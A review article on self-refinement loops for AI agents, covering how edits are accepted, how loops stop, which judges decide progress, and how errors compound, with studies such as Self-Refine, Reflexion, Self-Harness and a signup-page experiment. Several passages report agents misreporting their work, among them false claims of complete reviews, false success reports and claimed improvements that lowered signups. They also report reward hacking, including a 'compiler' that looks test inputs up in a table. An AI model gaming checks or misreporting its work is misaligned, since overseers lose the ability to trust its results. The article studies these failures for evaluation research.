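# Self-refinement loops for AI agents: when they stop, why they oscillate and how errors compound

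## What is a self-refinement loop, and what does it change?

A self-refinement loop is a cycle in which an AI model attempts a task, looks for the reason the attempt failed, edits something and tries again, with no human involved between rounds. The model is nearly always a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue the text it is given. The model becomes an agent when software lets it call tools, read the results and keep going until the task is finished.

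The loop edits text and code around the model, while the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, stay fixed. What the loop edits is called the artifact. An artifact can be as small as one draft of an email. It can also be a prompt, a memory file of notes from earlier runs, a skill file that explains one kind of job, or the whole harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that surround the model. The same model can do much better or worse depending on its harness, and engineers have mostly written harnesses by hand, one model at a time.

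*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on systems that help improve themselves. It separates bounded self-refinement, where a fixed outside evaluator determines what counts as better, from open-ended self-improvement, where the system also rewrites that standard. Nearly all the work it covers is bounded, as are the loops described below.

### One cycle, step by step

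For each task, a hypothetical agent gets a folder of files and has to total the expenses in them. Its prompt includes the line "Open every CSV file in the folder and add up the amounts" (CSV is a plain-text format for tables). In some folders, one month's figures are in an Excel workbook, so the agent skips them and reports a total that is too low.

The cycle begins when the loop's software runs the agent on twenty folders. A checker then compares each total with the right answer. Twelve totals are right, six are wrong because the agent skipped a workbook, and two are wrong for unrelated reasons.

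During the run, the software saves a trace of each attempt: the messages, tool calls, tool results and the checker's verdict. In a typical failed trace, the agent lists the folder, opens eleven CSV files and answers. The workbook is in the listing, but the agent never opens or mentions it.

Next, a model, often the same one, reads the failed traces and writes a diagnosis, which is an explanation of why the runs failed. The diagnosis may be wrong. For example, both "the prompt names only one file format" and "the agent makes mistakes in addition" could explain a total that is too low. The second is wrong, but it sounds reasonable to anyone who reads the verdicts and only skims the traces.

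The model then uses its diagnosis to write an edited version of the artifact, called a candidate. The candidate may replace the incumbent, which is the version the loop currently keeps. The correct diagnosis might lead to a candidate prompt with the line "Open every file in the folder, whatever its format", while the mistaken one might lead to "Check your addition twice", which does nothing about the workbooks.

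Both edits read well, so the loop has to run them. *Harness-R1* (2026) reports that when strong models edit a harness without rerunning the agent, their edits are valid and look sensible, but the gains are unstable and some edits lower the score. In the expenses example, the "whatever its format" candidate fixes all six workbook folders but breaks two other folders that used to work. Each of those two holds a backup copy of a CSV file under another extension, so the agent now counts the file twice. The candidate scores 16 out of 20.

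Whether the candidate replaces the incumbent depends on the acceptance rule. The simplest is greedy acceptance, which keeps a candidate whenever its measured score is higher than the incumbent's. The new prompt scored 16 against the incumbent's 12, so greedy acceptance keeps it, along with its double-counting. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a statistical test for this step, makes the same criticism that aggregate scores don't show which items an edit fixes and which it breaks. A stricter rule would have rejected the candidate, and a later proposal might have named CSV and Excel files specifically and scored 18.

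After that the loop either stops or goes round again, starting from whichever prompt it kept.

The twenty folders in the example are a selection set, meaning the tasks whose scores decide which candidate the loop keeps. The winner's score on this set tends to overstate how good it is, because the loop chose it for scoring well on those same tasks. For an unbiased score, the developer needs a held-out set of tasks that the loop never uses to write or choose an edit. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) saves snapshots of the harness during the loop, picks the one that scores best on a validation set, and runs the final agent on a separate test set only after all the rounds are over.

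*Beneath the Surface* (2026) puts the cycle into symbols. An agent is a pair $(M, H)$ of a frozen model and a harness. In generation $g$ an evolution algorithm $E$ produces a set of candidates

$$C_g = E(H_{<g}, Z_{<g}, D_{\text{evo}}; B_{\text{evo}}),$$

where $H_{<g}$ is the history of earlier harnesses, $Z_{<g}$ the evidence from evaluating them, $D_{\text{evo}}$ the tasks available during the search and $B_{\text{evo}}$ the budget. A rule $Q$ picks the final champion from everything in the archive, the starting harness included. So a loop can end by returning the version it began with. The definition also allows a new candidate to descend from any eligible earlier version, whereas the expenses loop always edits its incumbent.

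If a loop replaces its incumbent only when a candidate scores strictly higher on a fixed evaluator, the incumbent's score can never go down. *HarnessTTT* (2026), which uses such a rule, points out that this follows from retention and does not show that the model got better at proposing edits. The incumbent's score can rise in steps even when most proposals are bad.

### Revising one answer, revising the instructions

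Suppose the expenses loop kept the prompt fixed and revised only its answer for the current folder. The model writes a total, criticises it and writes another. If the new total is worse, the error affects only that folder.

An edit to the prompt carries over to later tasks, so the double-counting now affects every later folder that contains a backup copy, including folders that no checker will ever score. The next round of refinement also has to work from traces produced by an agent that double-counts. Chen and colleagues sort methods by this persistence, separating refined outputs, which are gone when the episode ends, from changes to a harness, which accumulate indefinitely. Good edits also accumulate, which is why people use methods that change the harness.

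*Scale and Selection* (2026) measured what happens when edits accumulate unfiltered. An optimizer agent repeatedly revised the harness of a robot agent, and in one set of runs every revision became the new base regardless of its score. With batches of 100 training samples, the success rate rose from 42% to 47% by round 5, then fell to 34% by round 8 and was 38% at round 10. In matching runs, a revision replaced the current version only if it scored higher, and 22 of 30 revisions at that batch size failed to do so. In a loop that revises single answers, a revision that fails to improve on the last one affects only that answer, but in the unfiltered runs it became the starting point for the next revision.

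### Origins in 2023

The answer-revising loop came first. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used separate prompts to have one model write a draft, give feedback on it, and rewrite it using that feedback. Earlier drafts and feedback stay in the prompt so that the model can avoid repeating mistakes. The loop stops after four iterations, or earlier if the feedback contains a stop signal, and normally returns the last draft.

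Gains were large on some tasks and close to zero on others. With GPT-4, the loop raised the share of programs sped up from 27.3% to 36.0%, and the score for writing a sentence around a long list of required concepts from 15% to 45%. The maths score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues traced the small maths gain to the feedback step. ChatGPT's feedback on the maths problems was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, which gave the model nothing to fix. When an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong, the gain grew to more than five points. The method also does not automatically work for agents. *Harness-R1* tried a fixed Self-Refine rule on three benchmarks, and the rule lowered the reward on all of them, by 2.6 points on average.

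*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) updates a memory between attempts instead of editing the answer. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and after a failure a third component writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to do differently. The actor reads the reflection before trying the same task again. The memory usually holds only one to three reflections, to fit the model's limited context. On 134 household tasks in a text-based simulated world, an agent with reflections solved 130 over a series of trials, while one that only retried stopped improving between trials 6 and 7. On a question-answering test, agents given written reflections scored 8 points higher than agents shown only their previous attempt, which suggests that the diagnosis itself helped.

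Both of those loops help with the current task, whereas *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) revises the prompt that a model uses for every later input. Its method, ProTeGi, runs the current prompt on 64 examples and collects the errors. It then gives a model the errors in groups of four, with a request to identify what in the prompt could have caused them. The paper calls the resulting criticism a "gradient", by analogy with the slope that determines which way a training algorithm adjusts a weight, though ProTeGi involves no calculus. A second request has the model edit the prompt to address the criticism, a third has it paraphrase the results, and the four best candidates go on to the next of six steps.

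On a sarcasm-detection task, the search scored 0.88 on F1, a measure of classification accuracy, when it carried four prompts forward. A greedy version scored 0.85, below the 0.87 from generating candidates once with no iteration. These are small differences on 150 test examples, but they're an early hint that more rounds are not automatically better.

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes OPRO, a method that improves prompts without diagnosing why earlier ones failed. OPRO shows a model a few sample problems and a list of past prompts with their scores, sorted from worst to best, then asks for a prompt that would score higher. Each step produces up to eight new prompts, which are scored and added to the list. On a set of grade-school maths problems, the search found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which got 80.2% correct,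 compared with 71.8% for the well-known "Let's think step by step". It's hard to see how a diagnosis of the failures would have led to that prompt. Yang and colleagues did find that weak prompts in the list could mislead the model, especially early on, which is partly why they had it write several prompts per step.

### Self-Harness

By 2026 researchers were applying the same idea to whole harnesses. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and GLM-5 could each improve their own harness without help from a stronger model or an engineer. All three started with the same deliberately minimal harness, consisting of a short system prompt and basic tools for handling files and running commands.

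The main test bed was Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, each with an automatic verifier. Zhang and colleagues excluded tasks that need images or unreliable websites and divided the remaining 64 into a "held-in" and a "held-out" split. Each round has three stages.

The first step is weakness mining. The system runs the current harness and gives every failed held-in attempt a signature with three parts: what the verifier finally rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed to that, and which general habit was behind it. It groups failures only if all three parts match exactly, so that runs with the same symptom but different causes stay separate. For example, two attempts may both time out, one because the agent kept exploring and the other because it retried a broken command, and these need different repairs. The system then ranks the groups by size and by how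 fixable they look, without choosing a remedy.

In the harness proposal stage, the same model, running under the current harness, reads this evidence along with examples of behaviour worth preserving and summaries of earlier edits. It then writes several candidate edits that must differ in substance. Each edit must be small and target one mechanism, and it comes with a record of the failure it addresses, its expected effect and what it might break. The model is supposed to skip failures that no harness change could plausibly fix.

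Proposal validation is the acceptance rule. Every candidate runs on both splits, twice per task. Writing $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{ho}}$ for the change in passes on the held-in and held-out tasks relative to the incumbent, a candidate gets through only if

$$\Delta_{\text{in}} \ge 0, \quad \Delta_{\text{ho}} \ge 0, \quad \max(\Delta_{\text{in}}, \Delta_{\text{ho}}) > 0.$$

A candidate that passes five more tasks on one split and one fewer on the other is rejected, even though the total went up. However, the rule checks only each split's total, so an edit that fixes six held-in tasks and breaks two others is still accepted, like the expenses prompt.

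If several candidates pass in the same round, the system merges them. The published algorithm makes the merged harness the new incumbent without first comparing it to the old one. The next round starts by measuring the merged harness, but the algorithm has no step to undo the merge if two edits that each helped alone interfere with each other.

The edits that survived are concrete. MiniMax M2.5 got an instruction to identify the required output file and create a first version as early as possible, plus a limit on long stretches of tool use. On a task that asked for a token count, the original agent explored the dataset until time ran out and left no answer file. With the edited harness, it found the right subset, computed the total, wrote the file and read it back to check. Qwen3.5 had been deleting its own work. After a series of failed edits to a script, it removed the script and stopped.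 Its new harness responds to tool errors with a reminder of which file is still missing. GLM-5 got instructions to make newly installed tools persist between command sessions and to move on from exploring to building.

Pass rates rose for all three models. Zhang and colleagues also ran the method on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where an agent has to fix problems in real software projects, and 180 from AppWorld, where it operates simulated phone apps.

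| Pass rate, initial → final harness (%) | MiniMax M2.5 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, held-in split | 43.0 → 50.0 | 15.1 → 36.0 | 47.7 → 57.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, "held-out" split | 40.5 → 61.9 | 23.8 → 38.1 | 42.9 → 57.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, both splits | 46.0 → 52.5 | 19.5 → 41.5 | 52.0 → 55.5 |
| AppWorld, both splits | 48.6 → 58.9 | 22.5 → 52.2 | 44.4 → 85.0 |

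The model never sees traces from the "held-out" tasks when it writes edits, which helps prevent edits that memorise particular answers. But scores on those tasks help decide which edits survive, so the tasks are part of the selection set. The two splits use up all 64 tasks, leaving none for an unbiased score. The sample is also small. The percentages correspond to 21 held-out tasks with two attempts each, so MiniMax M2.5's rise from 40.5% to 61.9% is a rise from 17 passes to 26 out of 42. The before-and-after traces make it plausible that the harnesses improved, but it is much less certain how much of the 21-point gain would carry over to new tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found only limited gains from harness evolution over simpler ways of using the same kind of effort.

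### Keeping an edit and ending the loop

Self-Harness has strict criteria for keeping edits, but it stops only after a number of rounds that the developer sets in advance. If every candidate in a round fails, it keeps the current version and begins the next round as usual.

That arrangement is sensible because one rejected edit is weak evidence about whether a better edit exists. The acceptance rule determines the incumbent after each round, and the stopping rule determines whether another round runs. *VISTA* (2026), a loop for agents that act in physical or simulated spaces, separates the two rules in its algorithm. A budget and a stopping condition control the outer cycle, and inside that cycle the loop keeps the incumbent when a candidate ties with it.

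Earlier loops often didn't separate the decision to stop from the decision to accept a result. In Reflexion, when an attempt passes the evaluator, the loop stops and that attempt is the result. That works for a task with one right answer, but not for a prompt that will be used on thousands of folders, where 16 out of 20 is neither a pass nor a failure. Self-Refine has a stopping rule but, for most tasks, no acceptance rule. When the model was inventing acronyms, Madaan and colleagues saw quality go up and down between drafts because a revision could improve one aspect and spoil another. They had the model score the aspects so that it could pick a good draft instead of the latest.

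Confusing the rule for when to stop with the rule for which candidate to accept can cause two problems. An expenses loop that stops at its first rejected candidate may stop after rejecting "Check your addition twice", with the workbooks still unread. A loop that returns its current prompt when the budget runs out may return an untested edit even though a better version is in the archive.

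## Who or what judges whether a round made things better?

In the expenses loop, a checker that has the correct totals scores every round. Most work has no answer key, so the developer has to pick another judge, and the options differ mainly in the evidence they use. The agent's own report covers whatever the agent noticed and mentioned. A second model can read the transcript and the edited artifact. Executed tests show how the artifact behaves on cases written in advance. Outcomes in the world, such as signups on a website or refunds in a database, show whether the work had the intended effect.

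A stopping rule relies on the judge's reports. Suppose a loop stops after two rounds without improvement. If the judge reports an improvement every round, the loop runs until it exhausts its budget, whether the artifact is getting better or worse. If the judge wrongly fails two good edits in a row, the loop stops too early. Requiring five rounds without improvement instead of two doesn't fix the first problem, because the judge still reports an improvement every round, even when the artifact is getting worse.

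Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed how much of a loop's apparent success can come from the stopping signal. Earlier studies, including the one that introduced Reflexion, had reported large gains from having a model review and correct its answers, using loops that compared each answer with the correct one and stopped when they matched. Under that rule, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on a multiple-choice test of common sense. When the model had to decide whether to keep its answer, accuracy fell to 41.8% after two rounds. The loop with the answer key could never change a right answer to a wrong one, and on a multiple-choice test even random guessing raises the score if the loop stops when a guess is correct.

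### The agent as its own judge

GPT-4 also got worse without the answer key, though by less. Its score on grade-school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds of reviewing its own work. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. They also attributed one of Self-Refine's best results, on writing a sentence around a list of required concepts, to a feedback prompt that described the task more fully than the first prompt did. With a better first prompt, a single pass scored 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered that to 75.1%.

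Results for newer models are more mixed. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open-weight models answer questions and then reconsider with no new information. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. It helped a lot in others, such as raising Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the grade-school maths problems from 17.4% to 43.0%.

Some simple accounting explains why a good model has less to gain. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $r$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and $h$ the share of right answers that it breaks. The change in accuracy is

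$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,h.$$

Phi-4-reasoning-plus got 1,220 of the 1,319 maths problems right on its first attempt. Revision fixed 27 of the 99 wrong answers (27%) but broke 31 of the right ones (2.5%), leaving the model with four fewer right answers than it started with. About half of the first attempts hit a length limit, so the model might do better with a higher limit. A model that could tell its right answers from its wrong ones would leave the right ones alone, and $h$ would be close to zero.

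Finding errors seems to be harder for models than fixing them. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems, including essays and law questions, and marked each answer against a checklist of about ten items. Over five rounds without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points on a score of about 31%, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When the prompt listed the checklist items that the last answer had failed, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4%. The comparison favours the guided loop because the hints came from the same checklist used for marking, but it does show that the model could make the repairs once it knew which ones to make. Even careful self-review can't identify the missing information when an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, as the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

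An agent's report can be wrong about what the agent did, as well as about the quality of the work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, to review sets of files that fit in their context. A file counted as covered if the agent had received a single line unique to it. Even by this lenient test, 67.9% of the 1,140 runs missed at least one file. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review in its final report or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

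### A second model reads the transcript

A reader who checked the tool calls would catch those unopened files, but model judges often give too much weight to how the agent describes its work. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied false success, where an agent reports finishing a task it didn't finish, such as a refund that never appears in the database. Five judge models read customer-service transcripts and rated whether the agent had finished the job. They were scored by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification in its prompt. Confident closing phrases raised the judges' ratings regardless of what had happened in the database.

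A simple classifier trained on word patterns reached 0.83 on the same benchmark, so the transcripts did contain a usable signal. The five judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four models from 2024 and early 2025, so today's strongest models may well do better.

If the judge is the same model as the agent, it also tends to rate its own work too favourably, which is known as self-evaluation bias. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) traced part of this bias to where the work appears in the conversation. Models wrote patches for real software issues and then rated whether the patches were correct. When the patch appeared in a user message in a new conversation, the ratings separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC was 0.89 when the model rated its patch in the same response that produced it, and 0.92 when it did so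 in a later turn of the same conversation. Telling the model that it had written the patch had little effect by itself. A loop can therefore easily avoid this part of the bias by opening a fresh context for each review, but that doesn't help with blind spots that the author and the judge share because they are the same model.

Repeated rounds give these biases more chances to do damage. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one copy of a model rewrite 23 college application essays over five rounds while another copy scored them and gave feedback. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and then levelled off, while human graders' scores stayed well below them and dropped in the last round. Scores from another copy of the judge, which saw one essay at a time with no history, stayed close to the human scores. The gap between the judge's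 and humans' scores was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but statistically insignificant when they saw different numbers. The gap was also smaller with GPT-4, and by the end the humans were rating its essays higher again.

This is reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure. It can happen without any intention to cheat or any change to the model's weights. The judge gives some edits higher scores for bad reasons, the author makes more edits of that kind, and the essay gradually gains more of the features that both mistake for improvements.

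### Tests that run

Confident prose can't sway the result of an executed test, but tests cover only the cases their author thought of. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how large the gap between passing the tests and doing the job can get. It gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests of each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group the rows. A hidden test would do both in one query, as the written specification already required.

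Agents passed nearly all the visible tests. With Claude Code, the pass rate on hidden tests was roughly 43 to 48 points lower under each of three search strategies, including one that always kept the best-scoring version. Among tasks that needed more than 25,000 lines of code, the largest gap was 100 points. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table. More rounds didn't reliably close the gap, and the most severe cases often got worse.

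Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. An agent that honestly builds every feature but fails to connect them leaves the same gap, and weaker models had larger gaps, which fits ordinary lack of skill. The cause makes little difference to the loop, because once all the visible tests pass, they can't distinguish a working database from a broken one, and a loop that stops at 100% will stop with either.

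### The signup-page experiment

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) compared judges by using the same agent and task and changing only who decided which edits to keep. The agent tried to get more signups for a web app by editing its landing page, signup steps and marketing copy.

A simulator stood in for the public. It computed the probability that a visitor would sign up from four features of the live page: whether it had a clear call to action, its size, the number of signup steps and the amount of text. It then counted signups in a fixed group of simulated visitors. It reused the same random numbers throughout a run, so chance could not make a bad edit look like an improvement, as it can with real signup counts.

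The agent could not reach the simulator because the two ran in separate containers, on networks with no route between them, and shared only the page files. To check this isolation, Park and Choi placed a secret string on the simulator's network. At the start of every run, they confirmed that the host machine could fetch the string and the agent could not. They also searched the agent's output for the string in every cycle and never found it.

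In each cycle the agent proposed an edit. If the judge accepted it, the edit went live, and otherwise the software restored the last accepted version. One judge was the agent's own report, which passed any real edit that came with a reason. Another was a model stronger than the agent, which read the agent's summary, the full files, the exact changes and its own past verdicts, but no signup counts. Its prompt made rejection the default and warned that decorative additions can bloat a page and put visitors off. The outside judge accepted an edit only if the simulator's signup count went up, and it gave the agent the numbers.

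Each of the three judges controlled three runs of six cycles, for a total of 54 cycles. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but signups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them.

| | Agent's own report | Stronger model | Simulator's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits accepted, out of 18 | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| Accepted edits that did not raise signups | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Real improvements rejected | 0% | 38% | 0% |
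| Signups at the best live version (mean) | 95.0 | 100.0 | 113.0 |
| Signups at the final live version (mean) | 76.7 | 86.7 | 113.0 |

All the loops improved on the starting page, which averaged 33.3 signups, because the first few edits fixed obvious problems. After that, the self-judged loop fell 19% from its best state. In one of its runs, the agent cut some signup steps and wrote a clear headline, and signups rose from 33 to 104 in three cycles. It then added a line about other customers, an email box and a testimonial, which together cut signups to 91. The agent logged six improvements. A rule that stopped after two rounds without improvement would have ended that run after the fifth cycle if it were based on signup counts, but would never have ended it if it were based on the agent's claims.

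The stronger model was a better judge than self-report, but it still accepted harmful edits and rejected helpful ones. Of the nine edits it accepted, four lowered signups. One of these, a styled banner with bullet points that the model described as a clean change, lowered them by 23. It also rejected three of the eight edits that helped, including two rewrites that raised signups by 15 and 16. Its reasons were sensible general advice about web pages, but it had no measurements of how visitors responded to this one.

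The simulator penalises bulk and gives no credit for testimonials, so one could object that it was bound to produce this result. Park and Choi reply that real website experiments show the same pattern, in which perhaps two-thirds of the ideas experts like fail to help. That makes a gap plausible in practice, but its size here depends on the weights they gave the simulator.

The control task is better evidence that the judge erred because it lacked information. Every judge had the task's five written requirements: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and 40 to 80 words of copy. On this task, the stronger model made no errors in either direction, and its gap with the outside judge disappeared. Half of the edits accepted on the basis of the agent's own report were still useless.

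In another variant, the outside judge returned only accept or reject, without the signup numbers. The final pages averaged 110.0 signups, compared with 113.0 when the judge included the numbers, and results from individual runs overlapped. So the benefit seems to come mainly from blocking bad edits, and there is little sign that the agent learned much from the numbers.

This is a small pilot with one agent model, one open-ended task and three runs per judge. The outside judge has a zero error rate by definition, because it accepts exactly the edits that the simulator scores as improvements. Park and Choi also changed their definition of an error after drafting the study plan. The draft counted only accepted edits with exactly zero effect. Under that definition, all three judges would have had a zero error rate on the signup task, because every accepted bad edit did harm. The new definition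 is more sensible, and they report both.

### When a model judge is enough

The control task also supports the case for model judges. If everything that counts as success is visible in the artifact, a capable model given the criteria may be all a loop needs, and using one takes far less work than building a way to measure outcomes. The near-perfect ratings of code patches in a fresh context support this too. Park and Choi themselves cite EvilGenie, a 2025 benchmark on which a model judge was highly effective at detecting reward hacking in code and hidden tests added little.

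Outcome measures can also reward the wrong thing. In the signup experiment, the agent removed a verification step and signups rose by seven, which the simulator counted as progress. The stronger model rejected the edit because it would only inflate the number of unverified signups, and many site owners would agree.

Even when a judge can see the evidence, it may not use it. Advani's judges could see the agents' tool results and were still misled by the closing message. False success made up only 3% of failures in telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently, compared with 45% in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks. The tasks also differed in other ways, so Advani does not attribute the whole difference to the independent check.

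Chen and colleagues rank the possible signals by reliability, with proof checkers first, then executed tests, model judges, and a model's own confidence. They present this ranking as a pattern in the literature, not a measured law. For a developer choosing a judge, the ranking matters less than whether the judge can measure what defines success. A test suite could not have predicted signups, for example, while a model judge made no mistakes on the five-item list.

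### A loop that stopped trusting its own score

A loop can also make most decisions using an internal score that takes little compute, and check that score against an outside one. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon in which agents edited the data and code for training a separate 30-billion-parameter model. In each of four rounds, seven agents tried different changes to the training recipe, while an eighth ran the unchanged baseline to help gauge how much scores varied by chance. The system tracked both an internal development score and the public leaderboard of a reasoning competition.

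The development and leaderboard scores rose together for two rounds, and both reached 0.84. In round three the development score jumped to 0.93, partly because of large gains on equation puzzles, while the leaderboard score rose only to 0.85. When the loop gave those puzzles less weight in training, the development score on them fell but the leaderboard score did not. The loop then rewrote its search policy to treat development gains as suspect unless the leaderboard confirmed them, and to request changes that might lower the development score. Round four ended at 0.89 on the development score and 0.86 on the leaderboard, 0.01 behind the best human entry.

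Chen and colleagues treat this as the first field observation suggesting that a loop can escape a corrupted improvement signal. But the developers had made escape much easier. The system fetched the leaderboard after every round, and rules it could not edit required it to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and watch the gap between the two scores. With the development score alone, round three would have looked like the best of the campaign. The evidence also comes from a single campaign that nobody has repeated. Because the loop used the leaderboard to decide what to try next, the leaderboard had become part of the selection set, so the final score of 0.86 may be somewhat inflated too.

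## What rules tell a loop to stop?

A stopping rule uses some record of the run to decide when to end it. The record can be a judge's scores for each round, the text of successive versions, the list of tool calls, the model's own statement that it has finished, or a count of rounds, tokens, minutes or dollars. Each record leaves something out, so each rule can stop too early or too late in different ways, and most real loops combine several rules.

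### Rules based on the score

Suppose a loop edits a prompt for eight rounds, and every version gets a score on the selection set. Round 0 is the starting prompt.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

A fixed cap ends the loop after a set number of rounds, regardless of the scores. With a cap of 8, a loop that returns its last version ends with a score of 0.63, although the version from round 5 scored 0.66. The same cap can be too high for an easy task and too low for a hard one.

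A target score of 0.65 stops the loop at round 5. A target score suits a developer who knows how good the artifact has to be. If the target is out of reach, perhaps because some answers in the key are wrong, the loop needs another stopping rule. A target can also be too low. In this run, a target of 0.60 would have stopped the loop at round 2.

Patience is the number of rounds without improvement after which a loop stops. With patience 2, measured against the best score so far, rounds 3 and 4 both count as failures, because 0.60 is below the best score and 0.61 only ties it. The loop stops at round 4 with 0.61, one round before the best version of the run. With patience 3, the loop continues to round 5, which scores 0.66, and stops at round 8 after three worse rounds, returning the 0.66 version. It runs twice as many rounds for a gain of 0.05. At round 4, the scores don't show whether round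 5 will be better, and extra patience adds rounds to the end of every run, including runs that won't improve any further.

Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *MAPRO*, write a version of this rule as a formula. Their loop edits the prompts of several agents that pass work to one another. If $S^{(t)}$ is the score in round $t$ and $\Delta S_t = S^{(t)} - S^{(t-1)}$ is the gain over the round before, the loop stops when

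$$\max_{i=1,\dots,T} \Delta S_{t-i+1} \le \varepsilon.$$

The loop stops when none of the last $T$ rounds has improved on the round before it by more than $\varepsilon$, where $T$ is the patience window (for example, three rounds) and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance.

This rule differs from patience on the best score because it compares each round only with the one before. With $T = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, the example run continues past round 4, since the step from 0.60 to 0.61 counts as a gain even though it only makes up for an earlier drop. The run stops at round 7, after two falls in a row. A score that alternated between 0.60 and 0.61 would never trigger a stop. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 fixes that, but it also ends a loop that gains 0.01 every round, even though ten such rounds would raise the score by 0.10. Using the best score so far as $S^{(t)}$ avoids the alternation problem,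 and with $\varepsilon = 0$ the formula then becomes ordinary patience.

| Rule | Stops at round | Score of last version | Best score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patience 2 on the best score | 4 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Target of 0.65 | 5 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Round-to-round gains, $T = 2$, $\varepsilon = 0$ | 7 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Patience 3 on the best score | 8 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Cap of 8 | 8 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

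Apart from the cap, these rules make no allowance for noise in the scores. A mediocre version can reach the target by luck. A lucky early score can also remain the highest even when later versions are better, so the patience rule stops the loop too soon.

### Passing a check

When a task has a clear test of success, a loop can stop once the work passes. How often this rule fails depends on the test. *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that has to write its own tests. An agent starts with a task description, gathers documentation from the web and writes skill files for the task. A separate model session, which has access to the output files but not the agent's reasoning, then writes the tests. The loop stops when they all pass. The benchmark's own tests stay hidden until the end.

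Of 84 tasks, 58 passed all the self-made tests, but 25 of those 58 got no credit on the hidden tests. Twelve of the 25 were near misses, eleven were partly right, such as a well-formed data file with wrong numbers, and two were entirely wrong. The opposite error was rarer. Of the 26 tasks that failed the self-made tests, eight passed the hidden ones. In three of those eight, the self-made tests were slightly too strict. In the other five, the testing process broke down, so the loop got a score of zero for correct work.

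A loop can also use a quick test to guide its revisions and a fuller one to confirm the result before it stops. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that repairs kernels, small programs that run on accelerator chips. The agent worked on 27 kernels that compiled and ran on Huawei's Ascend chips but produced wrong numbers. It tests each repair on a small set of cases. If the repair passes, the system runs the full set and checks that the kernel does the calculation itself instead of handing it to an existing library. Without the full set, the loop would have accepted 18 repairs, of which three failed the full tests and three had no valid full-test result.

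### Versions that stop changing

Some loops have no score, or have one that costs too much to compute every round. They can still compare each version with the previous one and stop when the two are nearly the same. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested this on a loop in which a writer drafts an answer to a question and a critic suggests changes. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model played both parts. A small local model turned every draft into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between consecutive drafts is

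$$d_t = 1 - \cos(e_t, e_{t-1}),$$

where $e_t$ is the embedding of draft $t$. The distance is close to zero when two drafts mean nearly the same thing. The loop stops after two rounds in a row with a distance below 0.06.

Shrivastava generated six rounds of drafts for each of 60 test questions, then applied every stopping rule to those same drafts, so any difference in results comes from the rules. The same Llama model scored the drafts from 0 to 1 on measures such as relevance and faithfulness to the source passages.

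| Rule | Average rounds | Tokens, compared with six rounds | Quality, compared with six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the first draft | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Always run three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Stop when drafts are similar | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| The same, plus a quality check every round and the critic's approval | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Pick the best-scoring round in hindsight | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

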